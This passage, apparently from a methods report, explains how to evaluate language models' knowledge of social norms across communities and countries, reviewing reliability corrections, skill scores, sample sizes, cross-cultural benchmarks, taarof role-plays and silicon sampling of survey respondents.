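To interpret the distance between a model's answers and human answers, a tester needs to know how far apart two samples of the same people would be. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) split the human answers to a questionnaire about belief in a just world into halves and found that they were 0.05 apart. The model's answers were 0.19 from the human ones on average, so sampling noise explains only a small part of that gap.

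Splitting the respondents also lets a tester correct a correlation. Eriksson and colleagues divided each society's respondents into two halves and calculated every average twice. For each combination of behaviour and situation, they correlated the two sets of averages across societies. Half a sample is noisier than a whole one, so they projected this correlation, *r_half*, to the full sample with the Spearman-Brown formula:

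*R* = 2 *r_half* / (1 + *r_half*)

*R* is the benchmark's reliability, the share of its variance that is not sampling noise. A model that reported the true averages would still correlate with the noisy ones at only √*R*, so √*R* is the ceiling. If the halves correlate at 0.68, *R* is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. The average ceiling in their survey was 0.90, so about a fifth of the measured variation between societies was noise.

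The model's answers also vary between replies, and the tester can estimate their reliability in the same way, by correlating two sets of replies. The corrected correlation is the observed correlation divided by √(*R_survey* × *R_model*). With a survey reliability of 0.81 and a perfectly consistent model, an observed correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.50.

Noise also lowers the compression ratio, because it makes communities look more different than they are. To correct for this, the square root of the covariance between the two half-samples can replace the survey's standard deviation in the formula, since the covariance contains only the variation they share. If a fifth of the survey's variance is noise, this correction raises a ratio of 0.45 to about 0.50.

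The correction removes only errors that differ between the two halves of the sample. If everyone in the sample is a student, both halves are wrong in the same way and agree very well.

### Skill over the majority baseline

Weather forecasters have long had to deal with forecasts that are accurate for uninteresting reasons, since "no rain" is nearly always right in a desert. *Forecast verification*, a reference page for the field, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, which is generally an unskilled one. For a community's norms, the natural reference is the majority's norm:

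skill = 1 − (model's error / error from giving the majority's norm)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does only as well as the majority's norm scores 0. Giving A's ratings for B produces an error of 0.5, so the copying model's skill is 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0 and the halfway model's is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The swapping model scores −1 because its errors on B and C are twice as large as the majority norm's. If a community agrees with the majority about everything, the formula divides by zero. The score is also unstable when the community and the majority nearly agree, so it is better to add up the errors over all the items before dividing.

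A model scores higher when it is compared with a weaker reference. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measures improvement over a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. Suppose 80 percent of a community and 70 percent of the majority approve of something, and a model reports 70 percent for the community. Its total variation distance is 0.1, against 0.3 for a fifty-fifty guess, so it scores 67 out of 100 by the basic form of the SimBench formula. Its skill over the majority is 0, because it reported the majority's figure. The tougher comparison can change the conclusion of a whole study. In da Silva and colleagues' tests, predicting the average of all groups for each group was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 cases.

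Skill also helps in interpreting the compression ratio. Murphy and Epstein, in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, split a skill score based on squared errors into a term for correlation and penalties for bias. Take one behaviour, use the average of all communities as the reference, and suppose the model has no overall offset. Their result then reduces to

skill = 2*rk* − *k*²

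where *r* is the cross-community correlation and *k* the compression ratio. At a correlation of 0.3, a model with exactly the real spread (*k* = 1) has a skill of −0.4, which is worse than giving every community the average. The best it can do is *k* = 0.3, with a skill of 0.09. So a model that has only a vague idea of which communities differ is right to keep its estimates close together, and stretching them to the real spread would make them worse. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) makes the same point about spread in general, since extra variation can simply be noise. If the correlation is close to 1, though, a low ratio is a plain fault, and stretching the estimates would fix it.

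### Why contested items need their own score

B agrees with A about talking and singing and disagrees about eating and shouting, so a model that copies A's judgements has errors of 0, 0, 1 and 1 for B. If the test adds 16 behaviours that everyone judges alike, the model's average error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although it is still wrong about eating and shouting. A tester can make almost any model look accurate by including enough questions on which communities agree.

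Shared items can also hide local knowledge. Suppose the halfway model is off by 0.1 on each of the 18 shared behaviours in this longer test. Its errors total 1.8 on those and 1 on the two contested behaviours. That makes 2.8 in all, compared with 2 for the majority's norm, so its overall skill is −0.4, even though its skill on the contested items is still 0.5. Only separate scores show that the model is partly right about how B differs from the majority and slightly imprecise about the shared behaviours.

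A tester should keep at least some of the items on which the community and the majority agree. If the test had only yes-or-no items on which they differ, a model that always contradicted the majority would get a perfect score, even though it would be wrong about every norm the two share. Stereotypes are often wrong in this way.

Hu and colleagues built one of their two test sets from questions on which groups differ significantly, but in a small sample some of those differences will be due to chance. If testers use the same respondents to select the questions and score the model, the model will lose marks for correctly reporting no difference on those questions. Testers can avoid this by using half of the respondents to select the questions and the other half to score the model.

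### Three checks on where the answer comes from

A good score may not show that the community's name affected the model's answers. To check, the tester can ask the same questions without naming a community and measure how far the answers are from each community's norms. Using both the survey's ratings and the model's own ratings for each named community is useful because the two can disagree. Eriksson and colleagues found that answers given without a named community closely matched American norms only when they used each model's own ratings of those norms. By the survey's ratings, the United States ranked between fourth and 24th closest of 90 countries. The researchers also confirmed that the American profile was not simply the most average one, which would have been close to almost any set of answers.

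The model's distance to a community's surveyed norms should also shrink when the tester adds the community's name to the prompt. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) made this comparison for countries' values. If the halfway model gives A's ratings when no community is named, naming B reduces its distance to B from 0.5 to 0.25. The two prompts should differ only in the name. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), the prompt without a culture tells the model to use its "default judgment", while the other asks for values widely shared in the named culture. That suits a study of a model's own values, but in a test of norm reports, the tester couldn't tell whether the name or the different question had changed the answer.

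A second check is to change only the community's name. The answers should change, and they should fit the new community better than the one it replaced. The halfway model's answers for B are 0.25 from B's ratings and 0.75 from C's. The copying model's are 0.5 from both. The swapping model's answers change as much as they should but fit the wrong community.

The hardest test uses neighbouring communities. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask models which country a norm comes from and offer the right country, another from the same region and two from elsewhere. A model with only a rough idea of the region can rule out the distant countries but not the neighbour. An equivalent test for a trade would replace "booksellers" with "record shops" as well as with "hospitals".

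Testing the model with the name of an unrelated group gives a useful baseline. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared a model's errors for people with two named characteristics with its errors for a random, unrelated characteristic. The median similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the same pattern, because the model made many of the same mistakes about everyone. The tester should also try several names for the same community, since *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different ways of signalling the same group were not interchangeable.

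The third check is to reword the question without changing its meaning, because the format alone can reverse a model's apparent bias. When Liang and colleagues asked whether a norm was universal or specific to a culture, the worst model labeled 70 percent of the universal norms as specific. When they asked about one country at a time, the main error was to tie a norm to a country other than its listed source, which the worst model did for 33 percent of the specific norms. Some of those answers may not be wrong. For example, they list the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as specific to China, but Japanese diners also follow it, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly answering that it applies in Japan.

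Some of the variation between wordings would appear even if the same prompt were repeated. Eriksson and colleagues found that their prompt was missing a space, so they repeated part of the study with the space restored. They compared the resulting change with the difference between two batches of replies to the original prompt, and a tester can do the same for any rewording. The tester should also choose the main wording before seeing any scores. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, the distance from the human answers ranged from 0.04 to 0.36 across most of the set-ups tried, so anyone who chose a set-up after seeing the scores could have reported an excellent result or a terrible one.

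### How many people to ask

A tester cannot mark a model wrong for missing a difference that the survey was too small to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of *δ* between two communities' averages, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*² ≈ 15.7 *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation among individuals in a community. If the majority's average is already known precisely, half as many people from the smaller community will do. With *σ* = 1.5:

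| True difference | People in each community | People in one community, majority known |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 71 |
| 0.3 | 393 | 197 |
| 0.2 | 883 | 442 |

With 54 ratings each, the median in the survey of 90 societies, two societies have to differ by about 0.8 points on an item for the survey to detect the difference reliably. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people.

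Real samples are often too small to detect differences between groups. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), 131 European Americans averaged 4.47 on a question about influence between people and their environment, 121 African Americans averaged 4.20, and 121 Chinese participants averaged 3.62, with standard deviations between 1.23 and 1.47. Detecting the gap of 0.85 between the European American and Chinese participants would have required about 35 people per group, but detecting the gap of 0.27 between the two American groups would have required about 415 per group. A model that gave both American groups the same average therefore could not fairly be marked wrong.

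Small communities are even harder to test because surveys often include few of their members. A single wave of a major American survey panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, according to Rennard and Xypolopoulos. A sample of thirty is enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 points from a known majority, but not one much smaller. Measuring the distance between distributions also takes a large sample. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the confidence interval around the earth mover's distance was about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 for groups of over 300. However, a tester can sometimes survey a large share of a small community, which reduces the sample needed. If a trade has only 100 firms, surveying 42 of them gives the same precision as surveying 71 from a very large trade.

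The test also needs enough contested questions. If they are yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses gets half of them right. A tester needs about 47 contested questions to have an 80 percent chance of telling a model that gets 70 percent right from one that guesses. If a trade shares nine out of ten customs with commerce at large, the tester would have to find the true answers to about 470 questions to get 47 contested ones.

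## Asking directly about everyday conduct, in one country and in ninety

Language models estimate Americans' views of everyday conduct better than nearly all Americans do, but they are poor at identifying how norms differ between societies. The same small group of researchers in Sweden found both results using almost the same prompt, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the contrast.

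### American norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 555 scenarios, which pair each of 37 behaviours, such as laughing, praying aloud and doing a jigsaw puzzle, with each of 15 settings, such as a church, a lift and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario, and averaged five replies.

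GPT-4.5 missed the true averages by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. Participants could only answer in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded GPT-4.5's estimates, and it was still more accurate than 553 of them. Three models released later did nearly as well. With rounding, Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate than 96 percent of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7 percent.

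This comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while each participant gave a personal rating. Someone who knows that most Americans dislike swearing on a bus, but doesn't mind it herself, scores worse if she gives her own view. *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), an admiring blog post about the study, describes the game as rigged in favour of humans because typical human answers define the right ones, but for any individual the opposite is closer to the truth. The standard errors in the study imply that people's ratings of a scenario have a standard deviation of about 2 points, which would put a typical person about 1.6 points from the average. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a report of a shared standard, not a personal preference. That is plausible for singing in church, but their data cannot show whether it is true.

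*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), by the same researchers, removed the mismatch by asking 320 people to estimate the population's average and comparing their estimates with those of six models. The models clearly outperformed the average person, partly because people often gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when estimating an average. The models' advantage is real, but outperforming the average person is a smaller achievement than outperforming everyone.

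### Why a second model adds little

Different models make similar mistakes. All four models in the 2025 study rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than the American participants did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Three of the models rated reading in church far too low. GPT-4.5 gave it 2.7, while the participants gave it 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.5.

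That correlation limits what anyone can gain by polling several models. If *n* estimators make errors of typical size *σ*, and the errors of each pair correlate at *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, averaging four models cuts the error by about 21 percent, and no number of models can cut it by more than 29 percent. Averaging 16 people would cut their error by 75 percent if their errors were independent. Consistent with this, the 2026 study found that averaging models helped little, while averaging people helped a lot because each person was wrong in a different way. Groups that mixed people and models did substantially better than either alone. Someone who already has one model's account of a custom will therefore probably learn more from a few members of the community than from a second model.

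### Ninety societies

Eriksson and colleagues first tested GPT-5 against the survey of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. Based on its results, they predicted that models would understate the differences between societies, and that they would track those differences better for behaviour that people consider vulgar. They registered both predictions publicly before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both held for all three. These models were recent in the spring of 2026, but their makers have since released newer ones.

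| Model | Compression ratio | Cross-community correlation | Correlation within a society | Mean error (points) | Level offset (points) | Respondents beaten, average society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.32 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.64 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 | −0.19 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.44 | 58% |

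Differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' answers as in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies accept a behaviour more than others. Depending on the model, the correlation across societies between its answers and the survey's was below 0.30 for 49 to 66 percent of the scenarios. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' replies raises the average correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

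The weak correlation is a more serious fault than the compression. With a cross-community correlation *r* and a compression ratio *k*, skill over the all-society average is 2*rk* − *k*², which is about 0.02 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are rough because the formula applies to one scenario at a time and ignores any offset, but they suggest that the models' adjustments for particular societies improved their estimates very little on average. Skill is highest when *k* equals *r*, and all four models had a *k* well above their *r*. So although they understated the real differences between societies, they still varied their answers more than their information justified.

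Most of the models' error seems to have little to do with culture. Their estimates for a given scenario had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29 points across societies, which implies roughly 0.6 for the survey. Guessing the survey's worldwide average for every society would then be off by about half a point, less than any of the four models. Averaged over all the societies, each model rated conduct too harshly. The models also exaggerated the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, with ratings spread 33 to 58 percent more widely within a society than people's.

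### Why both results can be right

A test in one country mostly measures whether a model can distinguish between situations, such as laughing at a party and laughing at a funeral, and those distinctions hold almost everywhere. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that cultures mostly agree on such matters and that the variations are subtle. A model can therefore do well in each of 90 countries separately with hardly any information about how they differ, as the copying model did in the invented example of conduct on a bus. The real models' correlations within a society, 0.83 to 0.87, are not far below the 0.91 to 0.95 in the American study.

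The United States is also an easy place for a model to look knowledgeable, because models tend to give similar answers when no country is named. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the answers of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by an average of 0.11 points from those they gave for the United States. GPT-5.4's differed by 0.20 points, which was still closer than for any other country. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States almost as close. These comparisons are with the models' own answers about the United States, not with the survey results, so a user who doesn't name a country may get an answer that is inaccurate even for Americans.

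Strimling and colleagues always named the United States in the prompt, so their result does not show how much naming the country contributed. A model that beats nearly every American also may not beat nearly everyone elsewhere. In the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 was closer to the local average than 92 percent of respondents in its best society, but only 2 percent in its worst. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on this measure, beat only 17 percent of respondents in its worst society.

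### Better on kissing than on bargaining

GPT-5's cross-community correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.12 for both bargaining and using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The survey had asked participants why somebody might disapprove of each act. The share who answered "vulgar" predicted the models' accuracy, even after Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how much societies differed. The shares who gave other reasons, such as that the act was inconsiderate, did not.

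With only 15 behaviours, a few can create such a pattern. The link survived when the researchers removed each behaviour in turn, but they never removed kissing and flirting together. Read cautiously, the results suggest that models have some real information about how societies differ over public affection and swearing, but very little about ordinary conduct. The bargaining result is discouraging for anyone who wants to ask models about customs of buying and selling, although it covers bargaining in places such as buses and funerals as well as in restaurants.

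The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. The researchers asked them for ratings for the present and for twenty years ago, and compared the difference with the change between the survey and its predecessor of 2000 to 2003. For three of the four models, the estimated and measured changes were essentially uncorrelated once the researchers left out listening to headphones, which has obviously become more normal. For the fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was 0.35. Asking a model whether a custom is still current therefore does little to guard against an outdated answer.

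### Are models better informed about rich countries?

The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies. Eighty-five of the societies had a score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. After the researchers removed each society's level offset, the correlations between this index and the models' errors ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. One possible explanation is that the models had learned more about rich countries.

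Most of that gradient disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. Development still predicted slightly lower error for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (standardised coefficients of −0.14 and −0.17), but it had no clear effect for the other two models. The spread of ratings probably matters because the models exaggerate the contrast between good and bad conduct, so their estimates are closer in societies where people draw that contrast sharply, whether or not the models have any information about those societies. The adjustment is imperfect because development and the spread of ratings correlate at 0.71, and no regression can separate them cleanly.

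A comparison between regions supports the sceptical reading. The researchers measured how much of a society's departure from the worldwide average each model reproduced, where 1 would be all of it. The models averaged between 0.18 and 0.29 for Western societies, 0.26 and 0.44 for Asian ones, and 0.18 and 0.33 for African ones, so they were no better at reproducing what makes Western societies distinctive. Answers about African countries were still the least accurate overall, with an average error of 0.78 to 0.97 points after removing the offset, against 0.59 to 0.70 for the West. Values may follow a different pattern from everyday norms. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

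### Asking in the local language

A model might have learned about a society mainly from text in that society's language, and an English prompt might not draw on that knowledge. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies using the survey's translations. The average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the cross-community correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The compression ratio improved more, moving 22 to 69 percent of the way to 1.

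The improvement in the ratio can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so much of the new variation between societies did not match the surveyed differences. The researchers then asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Asking in a country's own language rather than English brought the estimated differences closer to the surveyed ones for two of the four models, but the gain was no larger than its standard error for either.

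Algeria and Saudi Arabia are unusually easy to compare because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. If a model's estimated differences between the two countries matched the surveyed differences, the slope relating them would be 1. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. None of the four models usefully distinguished the two countries, and asking in Arabic did not help.

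Newer models also confuse the norms of neighbouring countries. Liang and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, by naming one country at a time and asking whether a norm was specifically tied to it. Every model wrongly said yes to a country in the same region more often than to either of two distant ones, by 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points. In another test, GPT-5.5 wrote statements that attributed a norm to the wrong country in its region, then judged how the models responded. Excluding one model that mostly refused the task, every model accepted the mistake or added a new one in at least 41 percent of cases. Some of the attributions counted as mistakes will be true, since neighbours often share customs. The comparison of Algeria with Saudi Arabia avoids that problem because the survey measured both countries.

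### Ignorance or poor calibration

A model could have information about a society and still fail to turn it into an accurate estimate. Eriksson and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish this failure from ignorance. However, the models exaggerated the differences between scenarios while understating those between societies, so they were not simply understating all differences. Poor calibration alone should also have left the order of the societies roughly right, which was nearly the case for kissing but not for talking.

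How the question is asked matters somewhat. The main prompt asked for the average rating that a group of respondents would give. When the researchers instead asked how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society, the compression ratio rose for all four models and the correlation rose for three, though no correlation exceeded 0.31. The prompt also asked for only a number. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated hidden reasoning before answering, typically about 300 tokens (word fragments), and had the two highest correlations. The models differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but a model might do better with more room to reason or the ability to search for sources.

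The survey itself could also explain the poor result, since its participants were volunteers and mostly students. Asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general changed its estimates, but only raised the correlation with the students' actual ratings from 0.28 to 0.30. The samples might also misrepresent different countries in different ways. The weakest of the survey's measures of values correlated with representative samples at 0.73. If its measures of norms are only that good, and the models' errors are unrelated to the survey's, dividing by 0.73 raises the models' correlations to between 0.32 and 0.45. Flawed samples could therefore explain part of the poor result, but probably not most of it.

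### Etiquette in 75 countries

Ratings of common behaviors, such as talking on a bus, leave out customs that exist only in some places. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested models on these customs with about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story, Michael finishes his plate at a dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The right answer for Egypt is that this is unacceptable, because a guest should leave a little food.

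Community insiders contributed to this test only indirectly. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with community members and checked by community experts and academics. GPT-4 turned the norms into stories. Workers in the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of 300 and endorsed 84 percent on average. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas records only each country's dominant culture, so the test cannot show whether a model has information about a minority in that country. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, likewise conclude from human judgements that a single national label hides variation within a culture.

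The best models of 2024 judged 51 to 56 percent of the stories correctly when the prompt gave only the country's name. In November 2026, Singh, Pathak and colleagues ran a corrected version of the test on two much newer models (*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*). GPT-5.6 Luna scored 56 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 65 percent, which looks like very little progress in two and a half years.

Most of the shortfall comes from a flaw in the test. About 30 percent of the stories are "neutral", meaning GPT-4 wrote them to accompany an irrelevant rule. In one, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is about dressing neatly. The test counts "neither acceptable nor unacceptable" as the right answer, but a model given the country but not the rule has no information about the clothing rule. "Acceptable" is then a sensible reply, and the test marks it wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash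 got none of the neutral stories right and GPT-5.6 Luna got 1 percent. Without those stories, their scores rise to 94 and 80 percent.

Those higher scores include many stories that require no local knowledge. Handing somebody a plate with the right hand, for example, is acceptable in India and nearly everywhere else. The stories in which somebody breaks a local rule are more informative, because the conduct often looks polite to an outsider. Given only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 97 percent of the acceptable acts but only 62 percent of the violations. When the prompt stated the rule, it recognised 96 percent of the violations, so it could apply a rule it was given. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 91 percent of the violations from the country's name alone.

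Gifts were the hardest subject for the models. Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 22 stories in which somebody breaks a Latin American rule about gifts. The best model wrongly approved one story, and the worst approved all 22. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal for a particular custom, even though the models in the 90-society survey did about equally badly overall.

### The taxi driver who refuses payment

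At the end of a ride in Iran, the driver may say "Be my guest this time". The passenger should insist on paying. This is *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people offer what they don't expect others to accept and refuse what they may well want. For *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 role-plays based on academic and cultural sources and used GPT-4 to produce 350 variations. Five native Persian speakers reviewed the resulting 450. Taarof is expected in 70 percent of the role-plays and would be out of place in the rest.

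The five models tested, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, date from 2024. Where taarof was expected, they responded appropriately in 34 to 42 percent of scenes. Native speakers did so in 82 percent, people of Iranian heritage in 60 percent and non-Iranians in 42 percent. These human figures are imprecise because each group had only 11 people, but the non-Iranians' score is a useful baseline for how often ordinary manners produce the right response, and none of the models scored higher. A standard politeness classifier would not have revealed the problem, since it rated 84 percent of the responses from one model, Llama 3, as polite or somewhat polite.

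The researchers also deleted the words "in Iran" from the prompts. This made little difference to the three larger models' scores, so naming the country had apparently contributed almost nothing. Translating the prompts into Persian raised the models' scores by 11 to 33 percentage points, a far bigger gain than local languages brought in the 90-society study. This is probably because taarof consists largely of things people say. A Persian text about a taxi ride may well contain the expected phrase, but there is no set phrase that answers how acceptable it is to eat on a bus. Including twelve worked examples in the prompt also helped, raising Llama 3's score from 37 to 58 percent on a smaller set of scenes. The examples may have drawn out information the model already had, or taught it the rule.

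This test measures whether a model follows a norm, so the low scores are only indirect evidence of how well the models would describe the custom if asked. A model might explain taarof perfectly to a tourist and still thank the driver for the free ride when it plays the passenger. *LLM knowledge of social norms* warns against the reverse inference, that a model that predicts norms accurately will also obey them.

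Some responses also describe the norms, and these descriptions can be wrong even when the behaviour is right. In one scene, a woman offers a co-worker some of her lunch. GPT-4o, playing the co-worker, politely declined, as taarof requires. But the reason it gave was that sharing food would be inappropriate in Iran, "especially given our genders", although the expected response is the same for men and women.

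## Simulating survey respondents and comparing them with real ones

In the taarof role-plays, a model played one character in one scene. In silicon sampling, a model plays hundreds or thousands of survey respondents, and researchers pool the answers. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found 75 preprints since 2023 that made substantial use of the method. The output looks just like real survey results, including tables for subgroups, so it is easy to trust too much.

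### Building a silicon sample

Lam and colleagues simulated the 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. The procedure, with their choices as the example, goes like this:

1. **Write the profiles.** Each simulated person needs a short description. A typical one, from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SocioBench*, is of a 31-year-old Australian woman who finished high school, has a partner and has no religion. Copying the profiles of people in a real survey gives the simulated sample the same mix of ages, incomes and so on.
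2. **Write the prompt.** It tells the model to answer as that person. Lam and colleagues added an introduction adapted from the survey's own interviewer script and an example of the answer format.
3. **Ask the questions.** GPT-5.4 answered eight questions about immigration and 19 about whether various kinds of conduct are ever justifiable.
4. **Repeat.** Lam and colleagues simulated each respondent 30 times, which made 60,360 sets of answers.
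5. **Weight and pool.** If the profiles do not match the make-up of the population, the researcher weights each group by its real share.

In symbols, the pooled estimate is

*P* = Σ *w_g* × *p_g*, summed over groups

where *w_g* is group *g*'s share of the population and *p_g* is the share of its simulated members who gave the answer in question.

Most researchers ask the model one question at a time and reset it after each, as in 66 of the 75 preprints. Lam and colleagues call this slow sampling and compared it with fast sampling, in which the simulated person answers the whole questionnaire in one go. They found that fast sampling was at least as faithful to the real survey and cost half as much.

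Resetting the model before each question stops one question from influencing the next, but, as Kumagae and Kaneko point out, it also means that only the profile connects a simulated person's answers. Two simulated women of 31 with the same education and religion could swap any of their answers without a detectable difference.

### From simulated opinions to a norm

Respondents to the Singapore survey give their own views on what conduct is justifiable, so the simulated answers estimate personal attitudes, and inferring a norm from them takes more work.

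To measure a descriptive norm, the researcher has to ask each simulated person what they do, while an injunctive norm requires a question about other people, such as "What share of booksellers would disapprove of this?" Under Bicchieri's stricter account, the researcher has to ask each person what they do, what they expect others to do, what they believe others think they should do, and whether they would still follow the rule without those expectations.

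Simulated respondents have to give those answers in the right combinations. Suppose 60 percent of booksellers follow a rule and 60 percent believe that colleagues expect them to. If these are the same booksellers, the rule looks a lot like a norm. If the two answers are unrelated, only 36 percent both follow the rule and feel that expectation, and many of the others who follow it probably have their own reasons. The totals are the same in both cases, so a silicon sample that gets every total right but combines the answers wrongly can't be used to distinguish a norm from a common habit.

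Another weakness of asking simulated people about one another is that they have no history of discussing a topic or avoiding it. This matters because the misperceptions in Riyadh were largest among men who seldom discussed women working. The same model generates both the simulated men's opinions and their beliefs about other people's opinions, and only a survey that asks real members both questions can show whether the simulated gap between the two is accurate.

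Researchers also have to decide whom to simulate. Singapore has a census, but a trade often has no reliable list of its members, let alone of their ages and incomes. Demographic details may also be the wrong ones to use. For example, how a bookseller treats unsold stock probably depends more on the size of the shop than on the owner's sex or religion.

### What the early studies found

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in 2023. They gave GPT-3 profiles of Americans surveyed by the American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys on voting, and asked it how each person had voted. *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of the early research, lists correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between the simulated and real votes.

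Those figures are high partly because Argyle and colleagues used tetrachoric correlations, which assume a continuous leaning behind each yes-or-no answer and run higher than ordinary correlations between the answers themselves. If both the real and the simulated voters split evenly between two candidates, correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 mean that 86 to 89 percent of the simulated voters picked the same candidate as their real counterparts. The profiles also included party and ideology, from which anyone who follows American politics can guess most votes. The method failed for independents, whose party affiliation doesn't indicate how they voted.

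In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues asked instead whose opinions a model expresses. They compared models' answers with the public's on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. According to *AI-generated survey data*, every demographic group in the study was more representative of the public than any of the models, and training on human feedback made the models even less representative.

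Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play respondents in the same election surveys and rate how warmly they felt towards various groups. The averages were close to the real ones, but the regression results often were not. These regressions estimate how much a person's party, education or race changes their answer when the other characteristics stay the same. *AI-generated survey data* reports that 48 percent of the coefficients were wrong, with the sign reversed in 32 percent of cases. A reversed sign would lead a researcher to conclude, for example, that education makes people warmer towards a group when it makes them cooler.

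These models are all obsolete, and much of the later research amounts to checking whether better ones have fixed the problem.

### How a good total hides bad groups

Averages can be right even when almost every group's figure is wrong. In an invented example, a survey asks booksellers whether it is acceptable to return books that the shop never put on display. One model halves the distance between each group's figure and 50 percent, which flattens the differences between groups. The other increases that distance by half, which exaggerates them.

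| | Share of the trade | Real approval | Flattening model | Polarising model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shops | 40% | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Chains | 40% | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| Online sellers | 20% | 60% | 55% | 65% |
| Whole trade | 100% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Both models miss the total by only one point, although each is off by 15 points for the independents and for the chains. The two groups' errors have opposite signs, so they nearly cancel when weighted and added. The real gap between the groups is 60 points, but it is 30 in the flattening model's answers and 90 in the polarising model's. A regression on either set of answers would therefore give a badly wrong coefficient, even though the total is nearly right.

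How much the errors cancel also depends on the mix of groups. In a region where 80 percent of booksellers are independents and the other two groups make up 10 percent each, real approval is 72 percent, but the flattening model gives 61 percent and the polarising model 83 percent. An estimate for independents alone is off by the full 15 points, because no other group's error offsets it.

Verasight, a polling company, has found this pattern repeatedly. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulations failing, but its figures are specific enough to be useful. In its first report, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, the average error for the whole population ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* repeats an earlier finding that errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest,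 even on familiar political questions where estimates for the whole population were within 4 points.

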